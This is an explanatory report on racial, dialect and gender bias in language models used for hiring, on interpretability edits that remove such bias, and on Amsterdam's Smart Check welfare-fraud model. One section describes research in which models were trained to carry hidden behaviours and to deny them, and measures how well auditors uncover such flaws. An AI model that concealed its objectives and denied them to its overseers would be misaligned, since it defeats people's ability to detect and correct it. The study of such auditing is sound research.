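In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a strong preference for white names when they tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They put different names on 554 real CVs and compared each version with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They treated the most similar 10% of CVs as the ones an employer would look at.

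White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better than female names in 51.9% and worse in 11.1%. White men did better than Black men in all 27 tests that compared them.

The models in the earlier study ranked CVs by their similarity to a job description, while those in the later study wrote out their reasoning and then made a yes-or-no decision on each CV. The studies used different kinds of models and different tasks, so their results can both be correct.

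The results also depended on which names were used. Wilson and Caliskan first used white names that were about five and a half times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the American population. When they used equally rare white names instead, the result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The original choice is more realistic, since Black applicants tend to have rarer names. But the reversal suggests that the models were responding at least partly to how common a name is. An employer who used the models could still disadvantage Black applicants, whichever feature of the name was responsible.

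Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made a better comparison over time in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by giving 14 models the same task. They invented 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job advertisements. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing any reasoning.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. That is a gap of 2.1 points, slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in the experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to large American firms. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women.

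The claim that bias has reversed since 2023 depends on a single old model, but the results for later models agree with Arcuschin and colleagues' findings. Both teams suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they trained models to avoid discrimination. Neither tested this directly, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. The trend may not continue, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

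Comparing groups with each other can also miss an effect they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to an otherwise identical CV without one. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the CV had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or white. Some other models gave higher scores to the CVs with names.

### Names and dialect

Models that favour Black names can still penalise the way some Black Americans write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation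 begins "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they asked models to complete a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like, and compared the probabilities each model gave to various adjectives.

The researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans. GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant", but it associated the dialect with "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models in the study, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models did not respond the same way to Appalachian English or to text with random errors, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not fully explain the result.

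The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was said to have committed murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases respectively. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are evidence of an association in the models rather than an estimate of harm.

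Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, to see whether training on human feedback had reduced prejudice. OpenAI had used this method, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer, on GPT-3.5. The study measured the average favourability of the adjectives that each model most associated with a group, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect it hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more prejudice against people who used it.

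The researchers think this happens because developers know about overt racism and remove it when they filter the training data and collect human feedback. No one had taken comparable steps against prejudice about dialect. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 covers only one pair of models, but the pattern has since appeared in many newer ones.

The largest replication, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), tested 19 models, including GPT-5. When a description carried a Black name instead of a white one, all 19 were more likely to call the person hireable, by an average of 3 points. When a self-introduction was in African American English instead of standard English, all 19 were less likely to call the person hireable, by an average of 30 points. The dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of introductions, but 14 of the 19 gaps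 were statistically significant. The advantage for Black names was limited to some judgements, and 18 of the models rated people with those names as less self-disciplined.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. It is easy to notice if Lakisha gets a lower score than Emily for the same CV, while a penalty for dialect looks like a judgement about writing. This explanation is plausible, though the study did not examine how developers trained the models. If it is right, an auditor who tested only names would find a model neutral or even favourable to Black applicants, even if the model marked down those who wrote in the dialect.

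A smaller study, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), found a similar effect when models had to assign people jobs. For 15 sentences in African American English, Anthropic's Claude Haiku chose janitor 14 times and software engineer once. For the same sentences in standard English, its choices were almost evenly split.

Judging texts together can make the bias worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between dialects was generally larger when a model saw both versions at once than when it rated each alone. For DeepSeek's model, the average effect was about 52% larger. Recruiters who ask a model to rank candidates are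 also asking it to compare them, so a test that presents one CV at a time could underestimate the bias.

Naming the dialect in the prompt also increased the bias of two models in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier finding that overt prejudice had faded. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while the newer study attached a dialect label to a particular text. Training may have led models to describe a group favorably without changing how they rate its dialect.

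The same team tried to correct Meta's model by training it to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others, and it was less reliable when the model compared texts side by side. Instructing models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

### What developers test

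Hofmann and colleagues observed in 2024 that evaluations of new language models commonly tested for overt racism but not covert racism. One widely used test is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions where the right answer is often that the question doesn't give enough information to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published BBQ results in system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany new models.

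For questions without enough information, Rajwal and colleagues give the scoring rule as:

**bias score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that choose a person) − 1]**

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions. In 80 answers it correctly says it cannot tell, in 15 it chooses the person who fits the stereotype, and in 5 it chooses the other person. Its error rate is 0.2, and its preference for the stereotype among the 20 answers that choose a person is (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.1. A score of 0 means no preference, though a model that always said it could not tell would also score 0.

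A model that screens job applicants usually has to choose between them, so a good BBQ score doesn't show that it would treat two identical CVs alike. BBQ also has no questions about dialect, and it can't detect biases that its designers didn't think of, such as a preference for formal writing.

Outside researchers can run matched-pair tests, but they tend to publish their results late. Every model in the studies described here was available by April 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones. A developer could test a new model on the same invented applications before release and publish the gaps in its judgments by name, dialect and writing style alongside its BBQ score.

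## Finding and removing bias inside a model

Matched-pair tests can show that a name or a dialect changes a model's decisions, but not how. Researchers study the how through interpretability, which includes two kinds of work. In the first, they explain individual outputs, for instance by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most affected a diagnosis. In the second, they examine the numbers a model computes while producing its output and try to work out what they represent. Researchers who can interpret these numbers can also change them while the model runs, which allows corrections that nobody could make without access to the model's internals.

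### Explanations and the cue nobody suspects

Suppose a hospital stamps its initials on some X-rays, and a model that estimates children's bone age learns to rely on the stamp instead of the bones. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an engineer who doesn't know about this would notice it from explanations of the model's outputs before the hospital adopts the model. A stamp is not a protected attribute, but a model can rely on a sign of race or sex in the same way.

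The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a false cue to the training pictures of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class. For the normal models they used as a comparison, the figure was below 10%. They then tried three types of explanation:

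- Feature attribution scores each pixel for its influence on the output, usually displayed as a heat map.
- Concept activation measures how far the output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes.
- Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an output.

The heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes, though not reliably the blur, when the researchers knew the cue and chose pictures that contained it. None of the three types reliably revealed that the model depended on the cue when the pictures did not contain it. Heat maps also produced false alarms, because they tended to highlight a tag even when the model ignored it. Concept activation produced fewer false alarms, but the user has to think of the concept first.

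Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had not been warned about false cues, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation, so no group clearly rejected the model. Among those who had been warned, only the group shown concept activation explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

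*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from models with and without a false cue, and concludes that some types of explanation may reveal a cue the user does not suspect. But an engineer may not notice a measurable difference between two sets of explanations, especially if she has only one model to examine.

### A concept as a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. If the list had only two numbers, each token would be a point on a map. Real models use thousands of numbers, so each token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, the activations for texts about women tend to lie further along a certain direction than those for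 otherwise similar texts about men.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this geometry to remove the influence of race and gender on hiring decisions. For race, their method works like this at each layer:

1. Run the model on texts about Black people and on matching texts about white people, and average the activations for each set.
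2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot do not dominate, and scale the whole to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Measure how far along u each of the two averages lies, and call the midpoint b.
4. Whenever the model processes a new text, move each activation v along u until it lies at b.

**v′ = v − (v·u − b)u**

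Here v·u is the distance of v along u, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

This example uses lists of only two numbers and omits the standard deviations. CVs with Black names have average activations of (4.5, 6), and CVs with white names have average activations of (1.5, 2). The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie 7.5 and 2.5 along u, and b is 5. The model now reads the same CV under two names.

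| | Black name | White name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the edit | (8, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Distance along u | 8 | 3 |
| Move needed to reach 5 | −3 | +2 |
| Activation after the edit | (6.2, 1.6) | (6.2, 1.6) |

The two versions are now identical, so the model must give both the same result, but the edit doesn't determine which result. If the model recommends an interview whenever the two numbers add up to more than 7, only the version with the Black name gets one before the edit (12 against 5), and both do afterwards (7.8 each). If the cutoff is 8, neither gets one after the edit.

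In a real model, two versions of a CV rarely differ in exactly the average direction, so the edit leaves part of the difference in place. It also erases anything else the model represents along u, which can make the model less capable. A cruder edit sets the distance along u to zero instead of b. In the example, zero is well outside the range between the two averages, so the later layers would receive activations unlike those they normally handle. When Karvonen and Marks tried this cruder edit on Google's Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

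### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks put different names on real CVs for IT jobs and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, some long and legalistic. With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. In four models whose weights anyone can download, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points.

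The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and they persisted after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

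Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias did not show in the reasoning. In a separate test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name or gender flipped the decision on 63 CVs, and the model never mentioned either as a reason. An employer who had tested its instruction only on the simple prompt would have had good evidence for the wrong conclusion that it worked.

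With the internal edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Deleting names from CVs would still have left colleges as a proxy for race. On anonymous CVs that mentioned a college, the unedited models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The edit reduced this gap too, although the researchers had calculated the race direction from invented scenarios unrelated to these colleges.

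The table shows what the edit cost. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

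The loss of knowledge is small except in Gemma-3 12B. The changes in acceptance rates are more troubling. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to correcting the bias, but that is unlikely to explain all of the rise in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower one adds only 6 points to the overall rate, but this model's rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit seems to have made its decisions more lenient for everyone. That may be fair to both groups, but an employer with 1,000 applicants would have 135 more people to interview and would need to reset its standard.

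The experiment covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and its prompts contained no detailed job descriptions. Editing a model also requires access to its activations, which employers who rent a commercial model do not have. Karvonen and Marks did not have it either, so they could measure bias in the commercial models but edit only the open ones.

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, they located race in a model's activations during university admissions decisions and tested whether an edit based on that finding would also work for hiring. It cut their measure of bias by 63% in a Gemma model but had little effect in Meta's LLaMA 3.2. They concluded that models represent race differently in different tasks, so each task may need its own edit. Karvonen and Marks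 used larger models and edited every layer, and either choice could explain why their edit generalized better.

### Removing a cue without naming it first

To calculate a race direction, researchers must already suspect race. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to remove a cue without specifying it in advance. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a very small language model, Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could score perfectly by detecting gender alone. They corrected it in four steps:

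1. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, broke the activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognise what a feature responds to.
2. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's decisions, and found 67 that mattered.
3. They read passages of text that strongly activated each of the 67, and judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Some, for example, promoted language associated with women.
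4. They set those 55 to zero. In one version they then retrained the classifier on the same biographies.

The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the answers of a classifier that does not use gender should match gender about half the time.

| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answers that match gender | Correct in the worst-served group |
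|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though its own training data gave it no way to separate gender from profession. When the researchers tried the same thing with individual neurons instead of features, they could not interpret the neurons well enough to choose which to remove.

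The method still depends on a person recognising an improper cue. Gender is easy to recognise in this task, but a feature for formal writing, which affects some models' loan decisions, might seem relevant to a professor's biography. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and the person would not see a cue in that remainder.

*SAEBench* (2025) turned the biography task into an automated benchmark that scores an edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieves. Marks and colleagues' edit raised accuracy by 26.6 of a possible 31.1 points (86%) before retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models and got similar accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time.

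In medicine, Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found features in Gemma-2 models that responded to both "African American" and "incarceration". This is direct evidence of a stigmatising association that a model's written reasoning might never mention. But the researchers had only mixed success when they used such features to reduce bias.

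### Bias inside, equal decisions outside

Some models represent groups differently even though their decisions barely differ by group. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model judged 100 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. It approved 32 with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names, so a matched-pair test would find almost no difference. The researchers then pushed the model's activations for the 32 approved white applicants towards the average for Black applicants. A strong push in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into rejections, but pushing in early or late layers had little effect. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly found no significant gap between groups in hiring rates, although the models' internal measure of a person's expertise differed by group.

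It is debatable whether the first model is biased. It treated the two groups almost equally, so it does not meet the definition of systemic bias used for the lender. A strong enough intervention can also produce activations that no real applicant would cause, so the flipped decisions show only what the model can be made to do. But a model that treats groups equally on one prompt may not do so on another, as Karvonen and Marks found with open models that looked fair until the prompt mentioned a company.

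An internal difference would therefore be most useful as a warning of unequal decisions elsewhere, and there is some evidence that it can serve as one. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that internal tests often indicated substantial bias where an ordinary input-output test found little, and that a different external test then confirmed the risk. Karvonen and Marks also looked for internal signs that would predict which models became biased in realistic settings. They found a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways to analyse them, and they could not predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

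### Race in medical images

Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but *Reading Race* (2021) found that ordinary image models can learn to predict patients' self-reported race with high accuracy from X-rays and other kinds of scan. The models could do this even when the researchers cropped the images, degraded them or added noise. If a diagnostic model relied on this information and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell.

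A model can detect race without using it to diagnose disease. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) examined whether diagnostic models use demographic information as a shortcut, and what happens when developers remove it. On new images from the same source as the training data, removing it narrowed the gaps between groups without making the models less accurate. The improvement in fairness did not carry over to data from elsewhere, such as other hospitals. Correction during training also did not guarantee equal results for pymetrics' applicants.

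A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore cannot rely on the developer's fairness figures. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* suggests that monitoring a model where it is used may be more useful than a guarantee at the time of sale. It also warns against removing every trace of a protected attribute. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for instance, and a model that ignored it would be less accurate and no fairer. In such cases, the attribute's influence on the model should match its real effect on the disease.

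### Testing the search with planted flaws

An auditor who finds no bias in a model may have missed it. To measure how often auditors miss flaws, researchers plant one in a model, hide it from the auditors and count how many find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered a planted objective in a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and others.

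Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and to deny having it. A person who has learned a model's behaviour can't investigate that model again, so they used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts afresh each time. The investigator made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

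| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have it continue many varied texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have it write the user's messages in many varied settings | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choose the first words of its answers to many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, and push its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods do not read or change the model's activations. Tools that do helped a little with the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the investigator slightly worse with the models trained most effectively to deny their faults. The tools often turned up relevant evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. Pushing models towards honesty also led them to confess to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time.

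One of the planted behaviours was a bias in favour of researchers at Anthropic. The model gave them only positive feedback and treated other people normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model repeatedly made up users from Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

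Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases closer to those in the health cases. They trained 163 versions of a smaller Llama model to prefer low doses for Asian patients, diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women or treat young patients aggressively. An AI auditor then questioned each model, and another model rated the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest, probably because the models' written reasoning mentioned race in 79% of the biased answers, gender in 44% and age in only 9%.

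The internal tools helped the auditor most on race, where it needed help least. All three tools tested raised its scores on race, but one of them, the push towards honesty, lowered its scores on age. In one case, that push caused a model to invent a prescription for lithium, and the auditor spent the whole investigation on the prescription without asking about age. Every model in this test had a planted bias, so the scores do not show how often the auditor would wrongly report bias in a fair model.

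In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one flaw each. The eight originals were unaltered, though not necessarily fair. A third of the copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, so that a patient who should have received a prediction of 50% received 27%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on the altered copies (96%), including every run with an underestimated subgroup.

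The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had specified in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but tiny irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on unaltered models, the auditor listed at least one problem. A hospital would need to check each item on such a list before acting on it, and a program can do this with further queries.

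Seeing a model's weights seems to matter less here than one might expect. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier experiment by the same researchers on simulated clinical models, AI auditors did as well without the weights as with them, provided they had a tool for calculations. But prediction models with a couple of dozen inputs are much easier to explore by queries than a language model, which accepts any text. Queries alone also cannot reveal a badly chosen target, such as cost in Optum's health score.

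Knowing how often auditors find deliberately planted flaws helps to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a hidden bias and the auditor never accuses a fair one. An auditor who finds 36% of biases, about the rate for chatting with the model in *AuditBench*, will catch 18 biased models and clear the other 82. Of those 82, 32 (39%) are biased. If the auditor finds 58% of biases, 21 of the 71 cleared models (30%) are biased, and at 96%, 2 of 52 (4%) are.

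These figures come from planted biases, and real ones may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may leave clearer traces than a bias that emerges on its own would. The flaws Liu and Yang planted were large, and the one their auditor missed was the smallest of its type. Their prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. The test therefore does not show how well the AI auditor would find a kind of bias it had not been told to expect.

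## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Before using it, city staff tested the model for bias, corrected the bias they found, and got good results when they tested again. When they tried the corrected model on live applications, it was biased in the opposite direction. Amsterdam's officials wanted to find any bias and were willing to pay to fix it, whereas Optum and New York's employers had reasons to leave a bias alone.

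Amsterdam was cautious because earlier Dutch systems had done great harm. The national tax authority had looked for fraud in childcare benefit claims with a model that used nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*. Tax officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The figure comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports.

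Amsterdam's model had no warning signs as obvious as those in Rotterdam's, which scored about 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 characteristics, including their fluency in Dutch. The Rotterdam model's code contained a bias test that the city never ran. Officials did run similar tests and found some groups over-represented among the highest scores, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). They removed some proxies and kept using the model until late 2021. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone who examined the model's input categories could have foreseen the bias.

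### A model that people could read

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

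The city intended Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first screening. It wanted the model to flag fewer applicants than caseworkers did and to find errors in a larger share of those flagged. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since recipients must repay money they were not entitled to.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcode. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which works out how much each input raises or lowers the score and adds up the results. Staff could therefore see why an application had scored above 0.56, the threshold for investigation. But analysts still had to count the model's mistakes by group to find the bias, as with COMPAS.

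The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it and objected to the use of personal data and to variables such as year of birth. The developers removed some of these variables, but in March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

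### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam defined fairness as an equal false positive share across groups. This share is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate instead divides by only the people whose applications don't need investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

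| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants were worse off by the last, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation.

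City officials chose the false positive share because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They thought the share of flags that are wrong reflects a model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Their measure can, however, hide a difference in how often each group's innocent applicants are flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have counted as fair, but with those base rates a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one.

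In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The analysts then measured the bias of the caseworkers the model would replace, which few organisations do before adopting one. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

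### How reweighing works

To correct the bias by nationality, the team used reweighing, also called reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. The standard version, devised by the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, gives each case this weight:

**weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)**

The fraction's numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and its denominator is how common the combination is in the data. Combinations that occur more often than expected get a weight below 1, and those that occur less often get a weight above 1.

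For example, a set of 1,000 past cases might include 400 non-Dutch applicants and 600 Dutch applicants. If caseworkers flagged 200 of the non-Dutch applicants and 180 of the Dutch, or 380 in all, the weight would be 0.4 × 0.38 / 0.2 = 0.76 for flagged non-Dutch cases and 0.6 × 0.38 / 0.18 ≈ 1.27 for flagged Dutch cases.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch, flagged | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
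| Non-Dutch, not flagged | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
| Dutch, flagged | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| Dutch, not flagged | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |

Before reweighing, 50% of the non-Dutch cases and 30% of the Dutch cases were flagged. After reweighing, the share is 38% for both groups (152 of 400 and 228 of 600), so being non-Dutch is no longer associated with a flag in the model's training data. Reweighing does not change any labels or delete any cases. Amsterdam adjusted its data in the same directions, but grouped people by Western and non-Western nationality.

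Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, worked out what these weights do to the scores of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, when group membership is one of its inputs. In large samples, reweighing multiplies each person's odds by the same factor for everyone in the group:

**new odds = old odds × (overall odds / group's odds)**

In the example, the overall odds of a flag are 0.38/0.62, or 0.61. The odds are 1 for the non-Dutch group and 0.43 for the Dutch group. The adjustment lowers the odds for a non-Dutch applicant with a score of 0.60 from 1.5 to 0.92, which gives a new score of 0.48. It raises the odds for a Dutch applicant with a score of 0.50 from 1 to 1.43, which gives a new score of 0.59. With Smart Check's threshold of 0.56, the non-Dutch applicant would no longer be investigated, but the Dutch applicant would be.

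Reweighing therefore narrows the gap partly by flagging more people in the group that previously had fewer flags. This may correct an injustice if past caseworkers were unfair to migrants, but if the labels were accurate, it moves suspicion onto people whose applications gave less cause for it. A city cannot use the calculation to determine which is true, because it is the same in both cases.

Ionescu and colleagues also ran 3,000 rounds of simulations with accurate labels. Reweighing roughly halved the gap between groups in how often a logistic regression flagged people. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed the change, as with the invented lender.

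Smart Check did not receive nationality as an input, so the new weights could affect its scores only through proxies. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that corrections affect groups less predictably in such cases.

### Results before the launch

In the city's tests, the corrected model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

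The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had widened, as had a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials about this kind of problem. He wrote that reweighing might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. An auditor can always divide the population into smaller groups, but each group then has fewer people to count.

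### The live pilot

The pilot took place between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports doesn't give the total number of flags, but found that investigations increased, when the city had wanted fewer.

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The table shows which group was worse off at each stage.

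| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighed model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighed model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Accounts conflict on whether the model was better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model's success rate was barely different from theirs. But the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

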